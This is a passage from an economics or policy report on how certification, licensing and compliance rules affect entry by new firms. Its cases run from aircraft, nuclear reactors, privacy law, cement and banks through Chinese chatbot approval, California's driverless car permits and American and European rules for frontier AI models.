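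Boeing also benefited from grandfathering. The FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to the original 737's 1967 certificate, so Boeing did not have to meet some newer requirements, including one for a modern system of crew alerts. A new company designing an airliner from scratch would have had to meet them all. The exemption gave Boeing a cost advantage over new entrants, but it also made the aircraft less safe by leaving pilots with a less helpful cockpit.

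Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and a manufacturer that pressures these employees faces civil penalties. Companies must disclose safety-critical software, and the FAA can't delegate the review of certain new features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also set a deadline for modern crew alerts on new aircraft, but in 2022 it exempted the last two versions of the MAX, provided Boeing added other safety features.

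In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put four bolts back. The FAA limited Boeing to making 38 MAX planes a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that employees who raised concerns could still face retaliation under Boeing's reorganised unit. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume some of the final safety sign-offs on individual planes, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors.

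American airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, while the FAA delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers. That record counts in favour of delegation for familiar technology. But MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, was new, and Boeing had a financial reason to describe it as familiar.

### What keeps new aircraft makers out?

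Bombardier's experience casts doubt on the idea that certification explains why Airbus and Boeing make most of the world's large airliners. The Canadian manufacturer's CSeries airliner cost about $6 billion to develop, and regulators certified it in 2015 and 2016. Even with certification, Bombardier could not sell enough planes to recover its costs, while Boeing pressed for heavy American tariffs on them. In 2017 Bombardier agreed to give Airbus control of the programme for one Canadian dollar.

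Mitsubishi's experience is better evidence against certification. The Japanese company began work on a regional jet in 2008, spent billions of dollars and gave up in 2023 without a certificate. It admitted that it had not fully understood how complex certification was. Mitsubishi knew how to build aircraft, having long made wings and other parts for Boeing, but it lacked experience in proving to a regulator that a complete one was safe.

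Nobody has cleanly separated the cost of certification from the cost of development. A careful manufacturer would bend wings until they broke and fly thousands of test hours even if no law required it. Certification adds documentation, waiting, and any redesign that the regulator demands but the engineers would not have chosen. These extra requirements apparently helped end Mitsubishi's airliner project, but Bombardier would have needed billions of dollars and loyal customers under any rules.

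### The price of a reactor licence

In nuclear power, the applicant also pays the regulator by the hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and it set its standard rate for 2025 at $318 an hour. A review that takes 100,000 staff hours would cost the applicant about $32 million, and the applicant can't know the total in advance.

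The fee is usually much smaller than the cost of preparing the application. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, reported spending more than $500 million, with some federal help, on the design and documents for its first certification. It applied at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished the technical review in August 2020, and the certification became final in early 2023. By then the company wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed another review and won approval in May 2025.

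A group of utilities in the western United States cancelled the first planned NuScale plant in November 2023 because the expected price of its electricity had risen from $58 to $89 a megawatt-hour and too few towns had signed up to buy it. NuScale already had its certificate by then. Six years of review is a severe burden for a start-up, but it does not explain why the price rose by half after most of the review was done.

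Plants that already have a licence also face continuing regulatory costs. The American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) estimates these at $60 million a year for the average plant, including fees, paperwork and equipment. At that cost, a 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90 percent of the time would pay about three-quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and a plant a third of the size would pay more than two cents. The Forum is a think tank that campaigns for lighter regulation, and its figure doesn't account for accidents that the spending may have prevented.

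### Why did America stop building reactors?

Slower growth in demand also contributed to the collapse in new American nuclear plants, which critics often blame on the regulator. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in a decade. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth dropped to 2 or 3 percent, and utilities found that they had ordered far more plants than they needed. They placed their last orders in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

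Regulation did make the plants already under construction more expensive, especially after that accident, because the NRC changed its requirements and builders had to redo finished work. But *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. It also found that safety rules explained only part of a later doubling in the cost of containment buildings. The soft costs are hard to separate from the costs of regulation, since some of the extra supervision existed to satisfy the regulator.

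Economists also disagree about how to measure the costs. A 2016 global history of reactor construction found that costs had stayed stable or fallen in some countries, notably South Korea, which suggests that safety regulation need not make reactors ever more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argue that the study's data were selective and that it relied on "overnight" costs, which leave out interest.

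The second objection matters for measuring the cost of delay. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion to build, and the company borrows the money in equal yearly amounts at 8 percent. If construction takes five years, the company owes $11.7 billion when the plant opens. If it takes ten, the company owes $14.5 billion. The overnight cost is $10 billion in both cases, so it leaves out most of the harm from delay, whether the regulator or the builder is responsible.

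Most of the cost overrun on the two Vogtle reactors in Georgia came after they were licensed and looks like the result of bad management. When the NRC licensed them in 2012, their owners expected to spend about $14 billion and finish by 2017. The second reactor opened in 2024, and the pair cost more than $30 billion. Workers had started before the detailed design was complete, many factory-made sections arrived late or defective, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. Regulation had also added costs before the licence, including the cost of redesigning the outer wall to withstand an aircraft impact.

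### Reactors under new owners

The second American experiment with economic controls began in the late 1990s, when several states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell at the market price. The NRC's safety rules applied to both.

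*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those that utilities kept. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse and seems to have improved, even though they also produced more electricity. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) confirmed the increase in output.

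The improvement in safety is less certain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a published comment (2019). Neither study found that competition had made the reactors more dangerous.

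Hausman's explanation is that safe reactors are more profitable because they spend less time shut down. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns two cents of profit on each kilowatt-hour, a day's shutdown costs its owner $480,000. A utility whose regulated price covers its costs has less reason to avoid shutdowns. But this incentive depends on a strict safety regulator that can close a dangerous plant. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules, or at a plant that is about to close. The law also limits what an owner would pay after a catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits can't replace the regulator.

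### Faster licences

Congress and the White House have both tried to speed up nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to charge less for reviewing advanced reactors, and the rate for those applicants fell to $148 an hour in October 2025. At that rate, the 100,000-hour review costs about $15 million instead of $32 million. The saving is welcome for a start-up but small beside the $500 million NuScale spent. The law also authorised prizes to cover the licensing fees of the first advanced reactors of several kinds, which is a sensible way to compensate the firms that go first.

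President Trump went further in his executive order of May 2025. He told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to cap the total hourly fees it can recover for each review, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. He also asked the agency to reconsider its assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation carries some risk. The cap should help small companies most, because they can least afford an open-ended bill.

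Congress had already ordered a new licensing framework for any type of reactor in 2019. The older rules were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a different design has to request exemptions or argue that a requirement does not apply. The NRC proposed the new framework, called Part 53, in October 2024. It sets safety goals and gives designers more freedom in how to meet them. This should help newcomers with unusual designs, although a goal can be harder to meet than a checklist if nobody knows what evidence the examiners will accept.

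The 18-month limit is riskier. If the NRC has too few reviewers, it may have to choose between missing a deadline and leaving questions unasked, as Carpenter and colleagues suspected happened at the FDA. Researchers could count the drug withdrawals and warnings that followed, but reactor accidents are too rare for that. Suppose 100 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is about 82 percent. If hurried reviews doubled the risk, the chance would still be about 67 percent, so two decades without a serious accident would be very weak evidence that the faster licences were safe.

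## What have privacy, environmental and banking rules done to small firms?

Drug and reactor licensing requires firms to pay for evidence and then wait for a decision. The EU's main privacy law imposes compliance costs without requiring firms to wait for permission, so it shows more clearly what those costs do by themselves. American cement plants and banks need permission, but economists have tried to separate the effect of regulation from everything else that keeps new firms out.

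### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after the EU adopted it. It applies to companies anywhere that handle EU residents' personal data. These companies must keep the data secure, let people see, correct or delete it, and have a legal ground for using it, such as consent. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger.

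Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to 1.9 million a year later. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47 percent after the GDPR took effect. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app they had already developed.

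Users lost little when the old apps disappeared, since those apps had only about 3 percent of usage. The missing new apps probably mattered more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. About one new app in 20 reached 100,000 installations within a year. If success were pure luck, cutting new apps from 200,000 a quarter to 100,000 would also halve the number of these hits. Hits fell by 40 percent, slightly less than new apps overall, so developers seem to have had some idea which projects to drop. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the value they get from apps if success is pure luck, and 17.5 percent if it is as predictable as the figures for hits suggest.

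These estimates assume that the GDPR caused the fall, but there was no unaffected group to test this against. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared. The share for developers in six countries outside the EU ranged from 38 to 50 percent. Foreign developers may have been reacting to the GDPR too, but we would see the same pattern if something else were removing apps everywhere.

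Google itself was probably removing many of the apps that disappeared from its store around the time the GDPR took effect. In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns point out that Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then began its first large purge of outdated apps. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar drop. Just after the law took effect, apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely as others to disappear from Google's store, which fits the view that the GDPR drove apps out. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

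The fall in new apps is better evidence against the GDPR, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have been the cause. The fall also lasted, with Google's store gaining only about 60,000 new apps a quarter in 2020. But some of the decline may reflect a maturing market, since both stores were ten years old by 2018. Janßen and colleagues counted apps rather than companies, so their results don't show how much large developers gained.

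### How much privacy did users gain?

Janßen and colleagues measured privacy by the permissions an app requests, such as access to a phone's location, contacts or messages. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 to 44 percent. It had already been falling, and adjusting for that trend reduces the drop to about two percentage points.

The estimated benefit of fewer permissions is based on earlier studies, in which people valued avoiding one permission at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. The average app requested 1.42 sensitive permissions before the law and 1.32 after it. Someone with 45 apps would therefore gain between $1.13 and $11.25 a year, compared with an estimated loss of about $29 from the missing apps.

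That comparison is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers put little weight on their dollar estimate of the loss. Counting permissions also leaves out what a company does with the data, how well it guards against theft, and the value of being able to see or delete one's records. Users can't easily observe most of this, so their choice of apps is poor evidence of how much they value it.

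### Why websites kept Google

Most websites use outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors or show videos. Researchers can record which vendors a site uses because a visitor's browser contacts each one directly, often sending data that identifies the visitor. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites, through a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France. They scanned the sites just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by December 2018.

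A week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15 percent from 14.5. Three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, which makes another cause unlikely.

Large vendors lost less than small ones. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The index is 1,000 for ten equal-sized firms and 5,000 for two. The index for website vendors rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171. Both figures are low because they cover many kinds of service and most sites use several vendors. In advertising alone, the index rose 25 percent.

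Google and Facebook account for the whole increase, and without them concentration would have fallen by 6 percent. When sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's dropped one, they kept Google's 99 percent of the time.

A website can be fined for how it shares visitors' data, so it has a reason to use fewer vendors and to keep those that seem legally safe. This may have done more to concentrate the market than small vendors' compliance costs did. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have offered either better compliance or a better product. Visitors' choices don't seem to explain the rise in concentration, which was similar on sites with and without a tool for requesting consent. A rule can therefore favour established firms even when newcomers can afford to comply, if customers who fear a fine prefer a familiar supplier.

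By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the level of concentration had both returned to their levels before the law. Advertising, the largest category, still had 6 percent fewer vendors per site and was 6 percent more concentrated. Weak enforcement probably contributed to the rebound, since European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020. The law may also have had a small lasting effect, because the number of vendors per site had grown by about 6 percent in the year before it, and that growth might otherwise have continued.

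The gain in privacy was just as brief, measured by the number of companies a site let connect to a visitor's browser. Johnson and colleagues could not observe what vendors did with the data or whether the remaining vendors raised their prices.

### The cement plants nobody built

Cement is heavy and cheap, so American producers ship most of it less than 200 miles. Each region depends on a handful of plants, and one more plant can noticeably lower the price. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Existing cement plants had to obtain operating permits, and new plants also had to pass environmental certification and testing. The industry estimated that each requirement would cost $5 million to $10 million per plant.

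*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) estimated how the amendments changed the sunk cost of entry, the money a new firm must spend and cannot recover if it leaves. Firms don't publish this figure, so Ryan inferred it from their behaviour. Ryan first used two decades of plant records to estimate demand, production costs, and how firms decided to enter, expand or close. Ryan then calculated what a new plant could expect to earn, and looked for the entry costs that would explain why firms built so few. For example, if a plant would earn $200 million over its life and few firms build one, the cost of entry is probably above $200 million for most firms.

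Firms opened 15 plants in the decade before the amendments and four in the decade after. Ryan estimates that the average cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from $183 million to $223 million. Other costs hardly changed, because the government took 12 years to issue final limits for the newly regulated pollutants. That delay helped Ryan isolate the effect on entry.

The $40 million increase is several times the industry's estimate for certifying a new plant. Waiting, uncertainty and the risk of refusal might explain part of the gap, since engineers' fees don't include them. But Ryan compared the same industry before and after 1990, so the increase could also reflect anything else that discouraged new plants in the 1990s.

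An engineering estimate also leaves out the harm to customers when a rule deters new plants, because it counts only what existing plants spend. Suppose a region has three plants and each pays $5 million to comply, so the estimate is $15 million. If the rule also deters a fourth plant, and customers pay $1.50 more as a result for each of the three million tons they buy a year, they lose $4.5 million a year. Within four years, they have lost more than the plants spent.

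Ryan simulated a typical region with two established firms and room for two more. With the higher entry cost, the region spent 40 percent less time with four active firms. The price of cement rose by about 2 percent. Customers lost about $63 million in present value, which gives less weight to later losses. The larger established firm gained $33 million, more than enough to pay for a $10 million permit. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts this result when a rule costs rivals more than it costs the dominant firm. In a simulated region with no established firms, every firm had to pay the higher entry cost and profits fell.

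After subtracting the gains to producers, Ryan put the national loss at $810 million or more. The standard error is $486 million, so a loss close to zero is within the usual margin of error. The estimate also leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, including the pollution avoided because the industry made less cement. The established firms' trade association mounted legal opposition to the law, so their gains from it don't show that they wanted it.

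### Why did new American banks disappear?

A new American bank needs a licence, called a charter, and must apply for federal deposit insurance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an average of more than 130 new banks opened each year. Afterwards, fewer than one a year did. Many people blamed regulation, and the timing seemed to fit. In 2009 the deposit insurer began requiring new banks to follow their approved business plans for seven years instead of three, and in 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of financial rules.

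Adams and Gramlich (2016), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, found that at least 75 percent of the fall in new bank formation would have happened without any new regulation. Interest rates were close to zero, and the weak economy had reduced demand for loans. Low rates are especially bad for a new bank because it has no older loans still earning higher rates. It also keeps about 22 percent of its assets in short-term funds, compared with 4 percent at a small established bank. Existing banks had also nearly stopped expanding into new areas, and rules that applied only to new banks can't explain that.

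To separate the causes, Adams and Gramlich estimated how the chance of a new bank opening in each American county depended on interest rates, population, income, unemployment and residents' credit records. They added a term for the years from 2010 onward to capture any change after the crisis that these factors didn't explain. They could then vary economic conditions and the post-crisis term separately in the model.

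Their main model predicts 136 new banks a year with the economy of 2006 and no post-crisis change. With the economy and interest rates of 2013 and still no post-crisis change, it predicts 34, which is the source of the 75 percent figure. With the healthy economy of 2006 and the post-crisis change, it predicts nine, a fall of 94 percent from 136.

The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause alone would have deterred most founders, and those whom both would have deterred are counted twice. Regulation may therefore have caused more than the remaining 25 percent. The post-crisis change may include the effects of new rules, investors' greater fear of risk, and any extra harm from interest rates near zero. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused between none and 93 percent of the fall. They show that the collapse could have happened without new rules,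 but they don't rule out that the rules contributed to it.

*Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026), which uses national data from 1960 to 2023, attributes the largest role in the decline of new banks to technology. Online banking lets a large bank serve distant towns without opening a branch, which leaves fewer places where a new bank could make money. The paper also reports that only nine new banks received charters in 2023, even though interest rates passed 5 percent that year, which suggests that low rates had not been the main obstacle.

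They found a smaller role for regulation, but measured it partly by the number of pages in the government's official journal, which covers every industry. Their measure of technology, total business investment in computers and software, has grown for decades, so it could also reflect other long-term changes. Neither model includes people who gave up before receiving a charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025) argues that the complex, multi-agency application deters many of them.

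### How large is the effect of a fixed cost?

The number of new entrants can fall sharply while the number of competing firms falls much less. Cement firms opened about three-quarters fewer plants after 1990, but the average number of firms in Ryan's simulated region fell only from about 3.6 to 3.3. The free-entry formula in Section 1 similarly predicts a fall from 3.6 to 3.2 when the fixed cost rises by 22 percent. Cement plants last for decades, so a region can go years without a new one and still have almost as many competitors as before. A fall in entry is therefore a poor measure of how much customers have lost, though it is useful as an early warning.

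A fixed cost also matters more when the newcomer expects to earn little. A $10 million certification is about 5 percent of the cost of entering the cement industry, but one meeting with a lawyer may cost more than a small app will ever earn. Privacy rules can therefore remove many products that hardly anyone uses, along with a few that would have become popular.

Critics can easily overstate how much a rule reduces entry, because governments often tighten regulation after a crisis, when fewer firms would have entered anyway. The GDPR did not follow a crisis, but it coincided with Google's purge. Simply comparing entry before and after the rule would have been misleading in both cases.

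Knowing why entry fell is not enough to know what would restore it. Low interest rates may have deterred most new banks in 2010, but the number of new banks had still not recovered by 2023, when rates had. Legislators today would learn more from an estimate of how many firms would enter if the rule were relaxed. Jones and colleagues estimate that a sizeable cut in the capital a new bank needs, one standard deviation of its historical variation, would add about seven banks a year, compared with an average of 185 new banks a year between 1960 and 2006.

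## What permits and rules for AI exist, and who has entered under them?

Some AI products already need official permission. China tests chatbots before the public can use them, and California has issued permits for self-driving cars since 2014. Both systems show who enters when AI developers must satisfy a regulator first, though neither was built for the risks that Altman described to the senators. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mostly face lighter rules. American and European laws require the developers of these models to publish documents and report incidents, but not to wait for approval.

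### Chatbots in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies that only do research or use a model internally are exempt. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these requirements apply to almost any public chatbot.

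Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as registration, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators made it more like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that there were two procedures rather than one, which could reconcile these views.

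The first is registration of the algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, the company then has to submit a report on its own safety tests, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives test accounts to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. If the CAC doesn't like the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. Companies never formally fail, but they can spend a long time repeating this step.

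The second procedure is effectively premarket approval. An app that simply calls a model the CAC has already accepted only needs to register with a local office.

A national standard, in force since November 2025, describes the tests. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination and copyright infringement. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a model can't pass by refusing everything.

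The list has no separate entry for helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. A model could therefore pass and still be dangerous in the ways that worry Western legislators.

Much of the cost is fixed. The list of blocked keywords must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly, however few users the service has. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the standard, which gave them a chance to favour requirements they already met. But younger companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax helped too, and apart from the fixed costs, nothing in the requirements obviously favours big firms.

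### Who filed in China?

Many companies have entered despite these requirements. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted about 300 services by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest count, in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 by 31 October 2026. The number of apps in the lighter category grew even faster, from 435 to 955 in ten months.

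Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* analysed a larger set of records from April 2025, which included the simple registrations, and found 3,739 tools from roughly 2,000 companies. Alibaba had 66 and DeepSeek only three, so the number of filings is a poor guide to a company's importance. State-linked organisations had 22 percent of the tools, and foreign companies had 0.5 percent.

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, the year the measures took effect, is the best example of successful entry. Within two years it was competing with the world's leading developers, so the requirement for approval evidently doesn't make it impossible for a new Chinese firm to reach that level.

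The filing totals are a bad measure of how much the rule deters firms, because local governments pay companies to file. Qian reports in *China's AI Landscape* that dozens of cities offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing (about $71,500 to $715,000). Suppose a company spends 800,000 yuan preparing a filing and the city pays it 1 million. The company gains 200,000 yuan by complying, so a rule whose fixed cost would normally deter small firms gives them a reason to enter. Some local governments also cite the number of models as a sign of innovation, which gives them a reason to encourage filings of little value. Trivium suspects that many of the "large models" in its records are lightly modified copies of well-known ones.

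Chinese developers also face little foreign competition at home. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, partly by their own choice. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024 but got Chinese approval only in July 2026, reportedly with Baidu and Alibaba as partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Commercial negotiations may explain part of the delay. Still, the clearest beneficiaries of the Chinese system seem to be domestic firms as a group, including new ones.

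Among domestic firms, those with an accepted model probably have a modest advantage. Qian found that a filing typically takes two to five months, and that the records list each family of models only once. DeepSeek's later versions, for example, don't appear separately. If developers can usually release updates without repeating the whole process, an established company can improve its chatbot while a newcomer waits for its first acceptance. The wait may be getting shorter, as GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing claim to have cut the average to two months by giving applicants individual guidance.

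China has no clean comparison group because the measures applied to every public service in the country from the same day, during a worldwide boom in the technology. Comparing public chatbots with services sold only to businesses, which often get lighter treatment, could mislead, because Bit Wise suggests that some companies may switch to business customers to avoid the harder process. Like the plumbers in Section 1 who moved across the state border, each of these companies would count twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other.

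There is even less evidence about safety, and nobody has measured how much harm the approvals prevented. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a recent enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is several times the number of accepted services and registered apps, so approval before launch hasn't replaced enforcement afterwards.

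### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for self-driving cars in three stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and finally applies to deploy them, which means making them available to the public. To carry passengers, the company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

California regulations approved in April 2026 require a company to drive its autonomous vehicles 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The company must also submit a "safety case", an organised argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish one stage in 50 days, but ten lorries at the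 same pace would need 500, a long wait for a start-up with no other income.

In late 2019, 65 companies could test self-driving cars in California with a safety driver, and only Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, could test without one. The number that could test with a safety driver had fallen to 30 by March 2025 (California DMV, 2025) and to 26 by October 2026 (California DMV, 2026). Around March 2025, Movemnt counted six companies with permits for driverless testing and three with permits to deploy.

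Seven new names, including Audi and the lorry company Kodiak AI, appeared on the first-stage list between March 2025 and October 2026, and eleven disappeared. A few of these changes may be existing companies that were renamed.

California's rules don't seem to be the main reason for the long decline. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022 because a profitable service looked too far off, and Argo had also tested in states with much lighter rules. Some of the companies that left later were Chinese-owned and faced a new federal ban on Chinese software in connected cars, which was meant to protect national security rather than road safety.

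The regulator had more to do with the exit of Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. In 2021 the DMV let Cruise carry passengers without a safety driver, while Waymo's new permit still required one, according to Hawkins, in *Cruise gets the green light to give driverless rides to passengers*. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

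The suspension removed Waymo's main rival in California, so it probably helped Waymo. But the DMV was responding to a specific danger and to doubts about Cruise's honesty, and nothing suggests it wanted to protect Waymo. A safety regulator that can withdraw permits will sometimes make a market more concentrated, even when it does its job properly.

### Is Waymo safe because of its permits?

Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in several states up to June 2026.

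The figure comes from the company, which has an obvious interest in it, but small errors in the comparison could not explain so large a gap. The record is less informative about deaths. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three in 270 million miles of ordinary driving, which is so few that chance could easily hide a real difference.

The comparison also can't show that California's permits made Waymo safer, because it compares Waymo with human drivers, not with driverless cars that needed no permit. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when Arizona required little more than a written assurance that the cars met certain conditions. With its money and reputation at stake, Waymo might have been just as careful in California without the staged permits. The permits may have done more to keep out or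 slow down less careful companies, which don't appear in Waymo's figures.

The state kept using its powers after Waymo received its permits. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, the same Fortune article reports. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. It kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

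A permit that limits where and how a product may operate lets the regulator withdraw permission for one dangerous use without closing the business. Here the regulator also acted on near misses instead of waiting for someone to die. But a start-up whose only service ran on freeways would have lost all its income, while Waymo could keep operating in the cities.

California doesn't have a clean comparison group either. States with lighter rules also have different roads, weather and customers, and companies chose where to operate partly because of the rules. California's experience is fairly good evidence that a service can grow fast while approval happens in stages, but weak evidence about how many more companies would have survived without the permits.

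### Rules for frontier models

No rule now in force for frontier models in Europe or the United States is a licence in the strict sense. The table shows the status of the main laws and proposals in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Permission needed before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Applies since January 2026 | No |
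| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | No |
| Senator Warner's bill | Blocked | No, but access 45 days before release |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No text published by mid-September 2026 | Perhaps, depending on the final terms |

The EU imposes the broadest duties. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documents, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The most capable models count as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

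The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model reaches the systemic-risk category, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The Commission can demand information, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw a model after release. The Act is therefore stricter than a disclosure rule but doesn't require premarket approval.

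The Act also contains a temporary form of grandfathering. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while newer ones had to comply from the start. This privilege is worth much less to an AI developer, which may replace its best model several times in two years, than it would be to the owner of a cement plant that lasts 50 years.

### Three American states

California's law is mainly a disclosure rule. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

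New York's law originally differed from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties, but the March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's, according to IAPP. The amendment also creates an oversight office. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. California's fullest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

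Illinois copied much of this and added audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. An audit costs money, but it is not a licence, because a company can release a model without the auditor's approval.

Because the three laws are similar, a newcomer can now write one safety framework that meets much of what all three require, rather than paying the fixed cost of writing a framework three times. KPMG (2026) suggests that the laws could become a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that similar bills exist in Michigan and Massachusetts.

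Brookings notes that much of California's law legally requires practices the major companies already claimed to follow. The law therefore adds little to those companies' costs, while a fast-growing rival would have to set up the same practices once it became large enough. But publishing a safety framework costs little for a company with $500 million in revenue. Smaller firms escape the heaviest duties, though that depends on where legislators set the thresholds.

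It is too early to know how these laws affect entry. California's has applied for less than a year, and New York's does not take effect until January 2027. Even with more data, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of a disclosure rule from that of the enormous cost of training a frontier model.

### Washington's accord and the Senate proposals

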